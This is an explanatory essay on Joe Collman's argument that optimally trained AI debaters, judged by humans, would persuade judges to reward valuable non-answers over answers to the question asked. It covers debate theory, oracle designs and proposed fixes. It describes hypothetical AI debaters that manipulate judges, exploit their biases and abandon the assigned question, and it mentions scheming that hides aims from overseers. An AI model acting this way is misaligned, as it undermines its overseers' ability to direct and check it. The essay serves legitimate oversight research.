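# Joe Collman's argument that optimal human-judged debate usually won't answer your question

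## How debate is supposed to produce answers

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed debate as a method for training AI systems to give true answers to questions that people cannot check for themselves. Two systems argue for competing answers, a judge picks the winner, and the winner gets the reward. The hope is that, after many debates, the winning answers will be the true ones. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers.

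Joe Collman questioned the last part of that hope in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* (2021), a post on the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend. He argues that even if the debaters are superb and the judge comes to believe only true things, the winning reply will usually not address the question, because a human judge who cares how the world goes will find something more important to reward than an answer.

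Irving and colleagues arrive at debate by considering tasks that are increasingly hard for people to supervise. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks, such as picking up a block, and a system can learn these by imitation. Other tasks are too hard for a person to perform, but a person can recognise when they go well. Hardly anyone could steer a robot through a backflip joint by joint, yet most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one, so human approval can serve as the reward. Approval stops working on harder tasks, where an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its objection might be spurious, and then someone has to point that out too. In debate, two systems keep correcting each other in this way until the judge knows enough to decide.

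### The rules of the game

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer (the two answers may be the same). They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from covering for the other. The judge also needs to be told what counts as winning, and Irving and colleagues give this example: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

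The debaters train by self-play, the method AlphaZero used to learn Go. One model argues both sides, and each improvement on one side forces the other to improve. To save human time, a second model can learn to predict the human verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, the system can give its opening answer without holding a debate. A verdict therefore matters mainly through its effect on what the debaters learn.

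Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would give Bob the win. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which puts her ahead. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge sees only this single line of objection and reply, not a survey of climates and beaches. A debater who switches to a different line is treated as having lost. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska.

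### Why the case rests on optimal play

A few sentences about passports are evidence for choosing Bali over every other destination only because the debaters are strong. If Alice opened with a mediocre choice, a strong Bob would name a better one, so a strong Alice opens with the best. The full reason for the verdict is the tree of every argument that either side could have made, which is far too large for anyone to read. The judge can still infer something about the rest of the tree from the one path the debaters took, because each debater would have left that path if a better move had existed. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go, who cannot assess the moves but can learn from the result who is probably stronger. The inference fails when the debaters are weak. If Bob falls silent because he has never heard of expedited passports, the judge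 can't conclude from his silence that Bali is the best choice.

The proposal therefore relies on optimal play, in which each debater uses the strategy that does best against the strongest opponent. Strong play favours the truth only if the truth is easier to defend. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, they hope that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by departing alone) both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the claim as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. The evidence is still mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a study with 507 human participants, found that debate helped people correct themselves but brought weaker model judges no comparable gain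 in most settings. There is also no assurance that training reaches optimal play. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, Amodei and Irving say that self-play has worked well for Go but comes with no theoretical guarantee.

The only formal experiment in the 2018 proposal used images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the image, and each committed to a digit, one honestly and one not. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That is a large gain with a judge that could only compare how strongly the pixels suggested each of the two digits.

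### What the complexity result assumes about the judge

The theoretical support for debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a procedure H that reads a statement and returns one bit, true or false. H runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. What such a judge can settle depends on the help it gets:

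- If H answers a question q alone, it can handle the problems in the class P.
- If one AI system proposes a solution x and H checks it, the reach extends to NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check even where they are slow to find. In symbols, the answer is yes when ∃x H(q, x), that is, when some x passes the check.
- If Alice proposes x and Bob may then make any reply y, Alice wins when she has an x that survives every y: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

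Each further turn adds another quantifier. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. PSPACE contains NP and almost certainly much more, including perfect play in a version of Go with a turn limit.

Counting the primes below a very large number shows how such a weak judge can do this. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which H tests for primality. A range of 2ⁿ numbers takes only about n rounds. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a judge can do even less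 work and still decide essentially the same class of problems, inspecting a number of transcript bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes this assumption as unrealistic and tries to replace it. The results also make an assumption about the judge, which is easier to overlook. In the 2018 theorem, the designer chooses H to suit the problem, and H performs the assigned check every time. H doesn't check whether anyone needs to know the number of primes, so a debater who answered the counting question with a cure for malaria would lose for not giving a count. If a person replaces H, the proof applies only to the extent that the person performs the same check. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave it to experiments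 to test whether people are good enough judges.

### Earlier worries about judges

Irving and colleagues worried about human judges from the start. They discuss belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, and ask whether people can judge debates about concepts they have never encountered. They also concede that no real system will play optimally, so what matters is how systems behave near optimal play. That behaviour, they write, "depends critically on the human judge and the instructions to the human", especially on how much the judge values hearing a better argument relative to seeing a flaw exposed.

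Two details of their proposal look different in light of Collman's later argument. First, they suggest telling the judge to punish a debater whom the other has shown to be misleading, even if the original question then goes unanswered. Second, their sample instruction never mentions the question, and the most useful true thing a debater could say need not answer it.

Kovařík and Carey (2019) model the debate game mathematically in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* They call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always ends in a correct answer, and they study a simple case in which the debaters take turns revealing single features of the world to a judge who updates correctly on each. If the answer depends on no more features than each debater has turns, the debate promotes truth, because either debater can reveal everything relevant alone. If it depends on one more feature,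 the error can be as large as possible. The judge in this model is a parameter of the game, not a player, so it has no goals. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge this simplification, and their list of problems for later work includes judges who start from mistaken beliefs and debaters who bribe or coerce the judge. A bribe or threat can work even if the debater couldn't carry it out, as long as the judge believes it. Bribery and coercion are closer to Collman's concern than bias is, because they give the judge a reason to depart from the rules.

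In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Abram Demski asked for a judging strategy that meets three conditions. It must make truth-telling the equilibrium, it must give useful feedback long before the debaters reach that equilibrium, and a human with some coaching must plausibly be able to follow it, both while the system performs badly and once it performs well. He found that the obvious strategy, ruling for whichever side seems more likely to be right, fails. His test case is a long list of numbers and a judge who can add only two at a time. The debaters should break the sum into halves, as in the prime-counting game. But a judge who distrusts them sees only unsupported subtotals and a few checkable pairs, which don't establish the total, while a judge who trusts the first debater believes the first answer and disregards the second debater's complaints. Demski also considered a rule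 that the first debater to say something false loses. It gave neither side a reason to break the sum down, because every extra claim is one more thing to attack.

Christiano replied that the judge's trust should depend on how much debate remains. With no time left, the judge makes a best guess. With N+1 steps left, if neither side challenges a statement, the judge assumes it could have survived a challenge in a debate of N steps. The judge's confidence can then build from short debates to longer ones, although Christiano called it an open research question how much the judge may infer at each depth. In practice, OpenAI told its judges only to assume both answers were reasonable, and he did not think greater precision was the bottleneck at the time.

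### Collman's question

Demski and Christiano were looking for the right instructions to give the judge. Collman calls his own question "essentially orthogonal" to that discussion: "When will the judge follow your instructions, and what happens if they don't?" He began by wondering what to tell the judge, then decided that what matters is how the judge will act. If the debaters are very capable, the judge will act however they can persuade the judge to act. Demski's third condition comes close to this point, but the judges who fail in Demski's examples do so because they cannot tell whom to believe, whereas Collman's judge may know exactly which verdict the instructions require and still give the other one.

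Better wording of the judge's instructions does not settle the matter. The judge prompt in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is far stricter than the 2018 sample. It requires the judge to decide solely on whether the first debater's original solution is correct, and to ignore persuasive language. An irrelevant but valuable reply would plainly break these rules, yet a judge with other priorities could still reward it. Theorists have mostly set this possibility aside. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) mentions only as a direction for future research the case where the person running the debate cannot enforce whatever policy they want.

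Collman was an independent researcher working on extensions to debate, and by September 2020 he was collaborating with Beth Barnes at OpenAI. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable grant-maker that supports much work on AI risk, lists $25,000 for him in its *September 2020* grant report (2020), on top of an earlier $10,000. The fund gave him a further $35,000 the next year (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021).

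Collman had in mind the rules from *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020), which describes debates in which people stood in for the AI systems and argued over tricky physics puzzles. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes' reading. Debates in unstructured text fell short because the dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer attention away from the weak part of the case. The team therefore imposed a structure. In each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it, and each supports that position with two to four smaller claims, all within 250 characters. Each may then object to the other's argument, and the opponent concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins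 the game. When the debaters reach the depth limit, or no challenged objections remain, the judge decides whether the claim together with the objection is "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone. Collman's argument requires only a human judge and debaters who can write whatever they like within the structure.

Barnes and colleagues also tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a debater caught lying loses, and anything both debaters accept is true. They grant that this assumption may be false in a given debate, but argue that this doesn't matter for optimal play, because the best strategy is an honest one as long as the judge prefers honesty to each dishonest strategy more than half the time. But that condition doesn't discourage a reply that is true and valuable but doesn't answer the question, because such a reply isn't dishonest. Discouraging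 it depends on the judge's readiness to make only the assigned comparison, and Collman's Question-Ignoring Argument tries to show that very capable debaters can talk a human judge out of doing so.

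## Why the winning reply ignores the question

*Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* gives the example of a debate about "What is 2 + 2?" Alice replies "4". Bob ignores the question and describes something people could do immediately to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). He adds a convincing argument that rewarding his reply is best for the world by the judge's own values. Collman expects Bob to win, even though the judge's instructions are to pick the reply that best answers the question.

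### The steps of the argument

The Question-Ignoring Argument starts from a consequentialist judge, who picks the verdict that seems to have the best results by the judge's own values, even against the instructions. Collman says that for such a judge, every debate has the same implicit question, "Which decision would be best for the world according to my values?" This is close to true by definition. He then makes a claim about people, that once the stakes are high enough, the judge will act on the implicit question and set the instructions aside. Most people wouldn't break a rule for a trivial gain and many would for an enormous one, but Collman gives no evidence about how large the gain has to be.

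He then argues that the stakes are always high under optimal play, because optimal debaters have hugely valuable information to offer. This depends on what "optimal" means. A debater with perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power surely knows something more important than almost any answer people ask it for, but one that makes the best use of limited knowledge and a model of fixed size might not. Collman is more confident about the unlimited case, but for some judges he expects the problem to reach limited systems soon after they become useful. Once a system is better than its users at answering "What question is most useful to ask next?", it will often know something more useful than the answer to the question they asked, although the extra value must still outweigh whatever harm the judge sees in breaking the rules.

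The most valuable information will usually have nothing to do with the question. People ask about sums or holidays for their own reasons, and the most valuable thing anyone could tell them is unlikely to be about either. A team asking how to stop an ongoing pandemic may be an exception, which is why Collman includes "usually" in his title.

Collman argues that Bob has to win even though the judge has already read his plan, because the verdict is a training signal that affects what the debaters learn to do in later debates. If the judge rewards "4", they learn to leave such plans out.

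Collman is more than 99% confident that this is a problem for optimal play with consequentialist human judges. That figure doesn't cover how many people are consequentialists in the relevant sense, or how close training comes to optimal play. He calls his views on what happens in practice more speculative, and is 70% sure that he hasn't overlooked a trivial fix and that developers can't safely ignore the problem. He also expected some readers to find the core of the argument almost trivially obvious, and it nearly is if the judge decides by consequences and the debaters can offer better consequences than a correct answer would bring.

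### Competing for a fixed number of bits

Bob could have written "4, and by the way" before his plan. If replies could be any length, this would answer the question without displacing anything else. But if a reply can contain at most k bits, the judge is implicitly asking which k-bit reply it would be best to reward, and any bits Bob uses for the answer are unavailable for other content.

The following illustration, made for this text and not taken from Collman, shows when the answer drops out. Let V(b) be the value the judge sees in rewarding b bits of other information, w the value of the direct answer, d the answer's length in bits, and c the cost the judge attaches to breaking the rules. A reply that answers the question and fills the remaining space with other information is worth w + V(k − d). A reply that ignores the question is worth V(k) − c. The debaters therefore drop the answer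 when

V(k) − V(k − d) > w + c.

The left side is the value of the information that the answer would displace. Even if Bob's plan is worth a million times more than "4", the winning reply could still include "4" if the last few bits of the plan add very little.

Let V(b) = 100·s·ln(1 + b/100), where s is the debaters' capability. The logarithm makes each extra bit worth less than the one before. With k = 1000, w = 1 and c = 5, the displaced information must be worth more than 6.

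| Capability s | Length of answer d | Value displaced | What happens to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 bits | 0.9 | It survives |
| 1 | 500 bits | 60.6 | Debaters drop it |
| 10 | 10 bits | 9.1 | Debaters drop it |

At s = 1, an answer survives if it is no longer than about 64 bits, or eight characters of ordinary text. At s = 10, even a single character is too long.

The loss from breaking the rules, c, depends on the rules. A judge told only to reward the most useful true information, as Irving and colleagues proposed, breaks no rule by choosing Bob. In that case c is zero, and the ten-bit answer disappears at a capability of about 1.1 instead of 6.6.

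A more important question has a larger w. With w = 100, even the 500-bit answer stays in the winning reply at s = 1. The answer also stays in if the debaters run out of valuable things to say. If their only great idea fitted into 300 bits, they would have 700 left for the question. Collman in effect assumes that optimal debaters don't run out, which is plausible for debaters with unlimited knowledge but much less so for real ones. He guesses that optimal debaters would use no bits to answer most questions directly, but is much less sure about debaters who are merely very capable.

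Asking a question does shorten its answer, because Alice can write "4" instead of "2 + 2 = 4". Collman acknowledges that this could matter when an answer is worth including only at the shorter length.

### Rewarding "4" and using Bob's plan anyway

One reader of the post objected that the judge can use both replies however they like, for example by naming "4" the winner and then acting on Bob's plan. Collman agrees that this is possible, but returns to the training signal with an example. The people who set the questions, the judge and the debaters are all in a building that is on fire, about to fall off a cliff and at high risk of an elephant stampede. They are unaware of most of this or are ignoring it. The question is what time to have lunch. Alice says there is a fire, and persuades the judge that this is true and that there are many other serious threats. Bob says one o'clock would be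 best. A judge who wants to hear about the cliff and the elephants has good reason to reward Alice, since whatever led her to mention the fire will probably lead her to mention the other threats.

Another reader thought this required an unusual theory of rational choice, and compared it to a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor rewards people who are disposed to turn down an extra prize. On this reading, the judge rewards useful information in order to be the kind of judge debaters give it to. Collman replied that no such theory is needed, because while training continues, the verdict affects the debaters' later behaviour in the ordinary causal way. The judge doesn't have to work this out alone, because a debater will explain it.

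Collman's reply succeeds as long as the judge believes the debaters are still learning. But the example is more persuasive than the general case, because a fire is easier to confirm than a plan for reducing existential risk. The example also relies on its other threats. If the fire were the only danger, everyone could leave and the judge could still give the point to the answer "one o'clock". It is also unclear how much one verdict changes a system that learns from many thousands. A tiny change multiplied by enormous stakes may still be worth more than the answer "4", but only a judge who accepts that kind of multiplication will act on it.

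### Whether the information could wait

Even a judge who cares about later debates might prefer to wait. If the debaters know something vital, people could let them finish the sum, think carefully about what to ask next, and learn it a few days later without teaching the system to ignore questions.

Collman answers that even a short delay loses a great deal. He estimates very roughly, and says he may be wrong, that the expansion of the universe puts about two stars permanently beyond reach every second. Allowing for a significant chance that humanity is alone in the universe, he puts the expected loss at 10²⁰ possible lives per second. He thinks the world loses far more by failing to reduce existential risk. Each second wasted that way might lose a thousand stars in expectation on wildly optimistic assumptions, and his own guess is closer to ten million.

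These figures won't persuade a judge who gives no weight to people who might one day live around distant stars. But an optimal debater would pick the argument most likely to win over that judge, so the objection works only if no convincing case for hurrying exists, and Collman asks how anyone could be sure of that.

His reply has another weakness. The judge already has Bob's plan, so a win for Bob can save time only in later debates, by shortening the gap between when the debaters learn something important and when someone asks about it. People could instead shorten that gap to minutes by following every ordinary question with an open one, such as "What should we know?" At ten million stars a second, even a one-minute delay would lose 600 million stars, so the reply still works for a judge who accepts Collman's estimates, but for anyone else it is the weakest of his replies.

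A judge might also follow the rules believing that a system that reliably answers questions is safer and more flexible. Collman responds that the answer "4" would still have to beat non-answers such as a suggestion for making debate safer. His response is only partly convincing, because a judge who values reliable answers would make them less reliable by rewarding any non-answer, even a good one about safety.

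Collman takes the related worry about training more seriously. If rewarding non-answers does serious damage to training, the judge has a reason not to do it, and if the damage is slight, there isn't much of a problem. He finds this plausible, but thinks it better supports a judge who favours the direct answer with some context-dependent probability p and the non-answer the rest of the time. Randomising changes little, because a debater who plays to win will answer directly only if p is above one half, and can argue for a lower p. The debater might say that training only needs to reward direct answers to important questions, so an exception for this unimportant one does no harm. Nearly every question is unimportant compared with the best thing an optimal debater could say. Collman's intuition is that concern for training prevails only when the non-answer isn't much more valuable than the answer.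 In the illustration, that concern makes c larger, but a large enough s still exceeds it.

### How good non-answers hide bad ones

The reader who wanted to use both replies also put a dilemma to Collman. If rewarding the non-answer is best, a rational judge will reward it and nothing has gone wrong. If rewarding it is harmful and people can know this, a rational judge will refuse. Non-answers would then cause trouble only when debaters manipulate the judge, and the value of the information would have little to do with the problem.

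Collman says he meant consequentialist judges, not perfectly rational ones, and admits he could have been clearer. He expects every human to have inconsistencies that optimal debaters would exploit. A judge may know that rewarding non-answers is generally bad and still believe, sometimes wrongly, that this case is different. People can't bind themselves to refuse non-answers, and if someone oversees the judge, the debater just has to persuade the overseer as well.

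His best response is that justified and manipulated verdicts look alike. If aligned systems always answered the question, a reply that ignored it would be a sign of misalignment, meaning that the system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. But if judges are sometimes right to reward non-answers, aligned systems will give them too, and a non-answer will be weaker evidence of misalignment. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, a non-answer multiplies the odds of misalignment by the rate at which misaligned systems give non-answers, divided by the rate at which aligned systems do. If aligned systems ignore one question in a hundred, a single non-answer can multiply the odds by as much as 100. If they ignore nine in ten, it can multiply them by at most about 1.1. People would then have to judge the system by the content of its reply, which they needed debate to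 help them check.

This answers the dilemma, because correct verdicts are enough to remove the warning. It also connects the argument to a danger that came to concern Collman more. In *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, he says a main reason for his pessimism about debate is that it doesn't seem to address failures such as scheming, in which a system hides its aims from its overseers.

Non-answers also give dishonest debaters more opportunities. Developers might find a narrow class of questions on which honesty reliably wins, or on which a dishonest answer could do little harm, and ask only those. That precaution is useless if the reply can be about anything. A debater could then look for the subject that best exploits the judge's biases, and Collman suspects that most judges would rather hear about a radical plan to save the world than be told to follow the rules.

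Another reader doubted that optimal play would produce useful plans at all. Very strong debaters might treat the judge as a program full of bugs, and win with a passage that puts the judge in a trance, or with a design for a perpetual motion machine that hides a division by zero in its physics. Collman agrees that debate could fail in many such ways, but he claims that non-answers win even if the judge comes to believe only true things. For example, "Your house is on fire" is an honest reply to "What is 2 + 2?" if the house is on fire. This defends the argument fairly, but if the reader is right about optimal play, Bob's useful plan is an optimistic example.

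### Why the problem arises in training

Collman doesn't claim that debate ends badly in the limit of infinite training. A system that always provided the most valuable true information would be wonderful to have, even if it never answered simple questions like sums. The difficulty is training it to that point, because developers steer a question-answering system by choosing its questions. Once the system ignores them, asking something different no longer produces different training data. Developers would have to change the world instead, since the state of the world now determines which reply is best. Each debate does change the world slightly by adding its output to what people know, so debaters who are aware of earlier outputs wouldn't keep repeating them, except for urgent advice that nobody has yet followed.

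Collman expects the change to be gradual. A debater might begin by clarifying the question, then adjust it, generalise it, add related information, and eventually leave it out, with stronger supporting arguments at each stage. A reply can give k − x bits to the direct answer and x bits to other information, and x can rise one bit at a time from zero to k. A reader pointed out that gradient descent, the usual training method, makes small changes to a model's parameters, not to the bits of its replies. Collman agreed, and said he had only wanted to check that a smooth path exists. In the illustration, the path has one large step at the end, because the judge deducts all of c when the last trace of an answer disappears. At s = 1 the drift would stop at a short answer followed by a long aside, and at s = 10 it would continue to the end. A judge who slightly penalised each small departure would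 remove that large step.

Developers might get all the work they need from debate before any of this happens. Collman thinks this is unlikely and wants a strong argument for it, though he has no strong argument against it. His turning point marks roughly when non-answers become tempting, but he leaves open how much useful work a system could do before then.

The incentive might also disappear when training ends, since the debaters no longer learn from the verdict. One reader suspected that they would keep ignoring questions out of habit. Collman expects them to stop, provided they know that training is over, because a system that can answer general questions at a superhuman level should be able to adapt to the change. But a system could work out that a direct answer would now do better and still not be disposed to give one. After training, it can reply without any debate, so there may be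 no judge to reward the adjustment. Collman's expectation is a guess about how training generalises, and his argument doesn't depend on it, because his concern is behaviour during training.

Collman also considered whether a debater could offer the judge a bribe that works with or without further training, by promising valuable information in one branch of the debate in return for winning another. He doubts this would work in the formats he had seen, because the two debaters usually have the same information to offer, and a judge who can outweigh early rewards with larger later ones hasn't committed to anything by giving an early reward.

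Debaters face the choice between answering and offering something better at every turn. They can support what they have already said, introduce new valuable information, or do some of both. Each further piece of support for a claim adds less, and at some point a new claim will impress the judge more. Collman therefore expects optimal transcripts to be full of important claims, each justified only enough to compete with the next one. The 2018 rule against switching arguments would forbid this, but it too depends on a judge willing to enforce it.

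A claim with little justification can still be useful. If people can test it with a cheap and safe experiment, hearing the claim may provide most of the benefit, and Collman says a system that produced many such claims would be great. The danger is a claim that only looks safe to test. Debate relies on the opponent to expose it, but an opponent who can gain more by presenting their own plan has no reason to do so.

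## Can the judge be kept to the question?

In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, Collman lists five ways to stop judges from rewarding non-answers and mentions two more in passing. He calls the list a lightly pruned brainstorm and doesn't think most of the ideas are promising. Some change the judge, and others limit what the debaters can say or what the judge can read.

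### Hiding the output

One repair adapts a design for oracles, AI systems that can do nothing except answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worry that a very capable oracle could still manipulate people through its answers. Their counterfactual oracle therefore earns a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote. With some small probability, an erasure event E occurs: the answer goes to an automatic checker, which waits for the facts and scores it, and no person ever sees it. Otherwise the oracle gets nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

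R = I_E · S(F, o).

Here I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, F is the quantity people asked about, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², which gives an honest estimate the highest expected score. The oracle can't gain by manipulating readers, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. Its best answer is the value it expects F to have if the answer stays hidden.

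That value can be wrong once people do read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden, but not when people saw them.

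In Collman's version, developers discard the output of every debate that a human judges and keep only the verdict, as feedback. They show an output only when the judge is a model that predicts human verdicts. Bob can then no longer argue that winning would give people his plan, but his case doesn't depend on that, because the verdict still affects what the debaters learn to do later. Bob therefore still wins, and the model learns to predict that human judges will choose him.

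According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a later forum post, counterfactual oracles are safer to the degree that they are blind to the consequences of their predictions. Solving Collman's problem requires a judge who is also blind to consequences. The automatic checker in the original design is, so using it to judge debates would solve the problem. But the checker only works if the facts eventually settle the question. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. Debate is supposed to help with questions that people can't check in this way.

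### A judge who keeps to the rules

Collman's argument assumes a judge who decides by consequences, so developers might look for one who doesn't. He imagines recruiting "Kant 2.0", named after the philosopher who held that some moral rules bind people whatever the results. One problem is that an optimal debater might talk this judge out of his principles. Collman suggests that the judge could change his mind after understanding updateless decision theory, on which people should follow the policy they would have chosen before learning the details of their situation.

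Collman also doubts that anyone would want a system based on such a judge's values. Some true answers are dangerous to reveal, and a judge who always rewards the correct answer will reward those too. A second judge, who does care about consequences, could filter them out, but Collman doesn't think this solves the wider problem. This objection is weaker than the one about persuasion, because a judge's values hardly matter when the question is arithmetic, though they matter a great deal when it is about what a government should do.

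One of Collman's readers proposed a less principled judge who doesn't think very hard about how a verdict affects later debates, but a debater can explain those effects to the judge. Collman also thinks that people who would still reward an answer about lunch when the building is on fire are very rare, if they exist, and that their values shouldn't have much influence. He concludes that a better judge, or a team of judges, can greatly affect when the problem appears but can't solve it.

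### A judge who follows the rules some of the time

Debate may not need a perfectly obedient judge. Collman considers a judge who favours the direct answer only with probability p. A fixed p produces either only answers or only plans, rather than a mix, and the following calculation, made for this report, shows why.

Each debater either answers the question or ignores it. A direct answer beats a non-answer with probability p, and two replies of the same kind are equally likely to win. Alice's chance of winning is:

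| | Bob answers | Bob ignores the question |
|---|---|---|
| Alice answers | 1/2 | p |
| Alice ignores the question | 1 − p | 1/2 |

If Bob answers with probability x, Alice wins with probability x/2 + (1 − x)p by answering and x(1 − p) + (1 − x)/2 by ignoring the question. The difference is

p − 1/2,

whatever x is. At p = 0.51 both debaters always answer, and at p = 0.49 neither ever does. They are indifferent only at exactly one half. Close to that point the incentive is also weak. At p = 0.55, answering raises a debater's chance of winning by only five percentage points, which training may take a long time to pick up. The calculation leaves out replies that do both, such as a short answer followed by a plan.

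If the debaters don't know which judge they will get, only the average p matters. Suppose 60% of judges always reward the direct answer and 40% always reward the non-answer. Then the average p is 0.6, and the debaters answer every time, even in front of the 40%. Developers would therefore need only a dependable majority of judges who reward the direct answer, although optimal debaters would try to persuade some of that majority to reward the non-answer instead.

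There will only be a mixture if the debaters learn the result of the draw beforehand. The judge might announce before each debate whether answers or plans will win, and the debaters would adapt. But then the judge has to stick to the announcement while Bob explains why this debate should be an exception, and Collman doesn't think people can bind themselves like that. A mixture could also arise across questions. If p varies in a way the debaters can predict, they will answer the questions where p is above one half, which are probably the important ones, and ignore the rest.

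### An advocate for the rules

Developers could add an agent whose only job is to argue that the judge should follow the rules. But a human would probably have to reward this advocate during training, which brings back the original difficulty unless someone like Kant 2.0 is available. Collman also points out that if a persuasive argument for the rules existed, optimal debaters would know it and be ready to use it, so the safest choice would be to answer the question directly. If optimal debaters don't answer it, that is because no such argument exists.

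This reasoning has the same threshold as the calculation, since Collman says that no debater will rely entirely on a plea to follow the rules if it works less than half the time. He still gives the advocate some credit, because it might succeed in 30% of cases and provide a "saving throw" (a last-chance dice roll in role-playing games). That is too generous in the two-choice game, because at p = 0.3 both debaters ignore the question, so an advocate who persuades the judge has no direct answer to defend. At most, the judge could reject both replies, which might block a bad plan but would leave the question unanswered.

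An advocate could still make a difference in close cases. A debater has to fit both an answer and a plea for the rules into k bits, but an advocate with a separate allowance can make the plea at length. That might raise p from just below one half to just above it.

### Judging one step at a time

Collman expects less trouble from formats in which the judge rules on one step of the argument without seeing the rest. Christiano's answer to Demski moves toward such a format by having the judge assume that unchallenged statements could survive a shorter debate. The judge would probably see the conclusion that the rules should be broken but not the debater's reasons for it. Collman thinks a judge who is told to do X and to assume that the displayed conclusions are true will probably do X, even if one of those conclusions is "Don't do X". But he is wary of claiming that a superintelligence couldn't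 persuade a well-trained judge in 1,000 characters.

Some non-answers need no supporting argument. A judge who reads "Your house is on fire" can work out why it matters. Local judging is more effective against an elaborate plan whose value takes pages to explain.

The rules that Barnes and colleagues tested are only partly local. The verdict depends on the last and narrowest round, but the judge also receives all the earlier rounds, because the final claims may not make sense without them. In one of their physics debates, a debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The displacement does rise if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but then the overflow doesn't follow. It doesn't rise if the term means the ice and the air together. A judge who sees only one of these steps can't catch the change of meaning. Barnes and colleagues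 respond with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, before the opponent could know which meaning would be convenient.

An experiment by Ought (2020), a research non-profit, gives an idea of how much the missing context matters. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote a true or false claim about each, supported by smaller claims and quotations. Other experts added quotations as rebuttals. Each participant then rated one step without seeing the others, and the method accepted a claim only if all its steps passed. Across 49 claims with two levels of support, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones under the best settings. But Ought picked those settings after seeing the results. Under two other settings that Ought reported, only 60% of the accepted claims were true.

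Participants often failed to notice that evidence was missing. For example, one false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotations supporting it called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review suggested that they were older, but no short quotation from it made that clear. Nobody in the experiment tried to draw the judges away from a question, so the results concern the drawback of local judging and don't test its benefit.

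### Restricting the answers

If the only permitted replies to "What is 2 + 2?" are 3, 4 and 5, Bob can't reply with a plan. A judge could in principle still choose a wrong number because of the consequences, but Collman grants that the restriction seems to remove the problem in practice.

Another reason to agree with him is that Alice knows everything Bob knows. Bob can still describe his plan while arguing for 5, but she can describe the same plan while arguing for 4, so a judge who wants more plans has no reason to prefer the wrong number. However, the judge may get less evidence about the sum if both debaters spend their words on plans.

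The drawback of a fixed list of answers is that someone has to know the possible answers in advance. For other questions, people would have to narrow the answer down through a series of debates. Twenty yes/no debates can distinguish about a million answers, but spelling out a 1,000-bit reply takes a thousand. Collman worries that people would prefer a faster and less safe system, in which case the slow one's safety would hardly matter. A fixed list can also be dangerous when the question rests on a mistake. If a doctor asks which of two drugs to give a patient who is allergic to both, either answer does harm. Adding "neither" to the list would help, but it wouldn't tell the doctor about the allergy.

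Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a similar design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a list of answers that people believe are safe. They warn against combining short answers into a long one. Suppose a five-bit answer is safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so answering it takes ten bits. Two oracles could supply five bits each, but unless someone can check the first half before asking for the second, each could supply half of a dangerous message. In debate, too, combining many small answers partly undoes the restriction.

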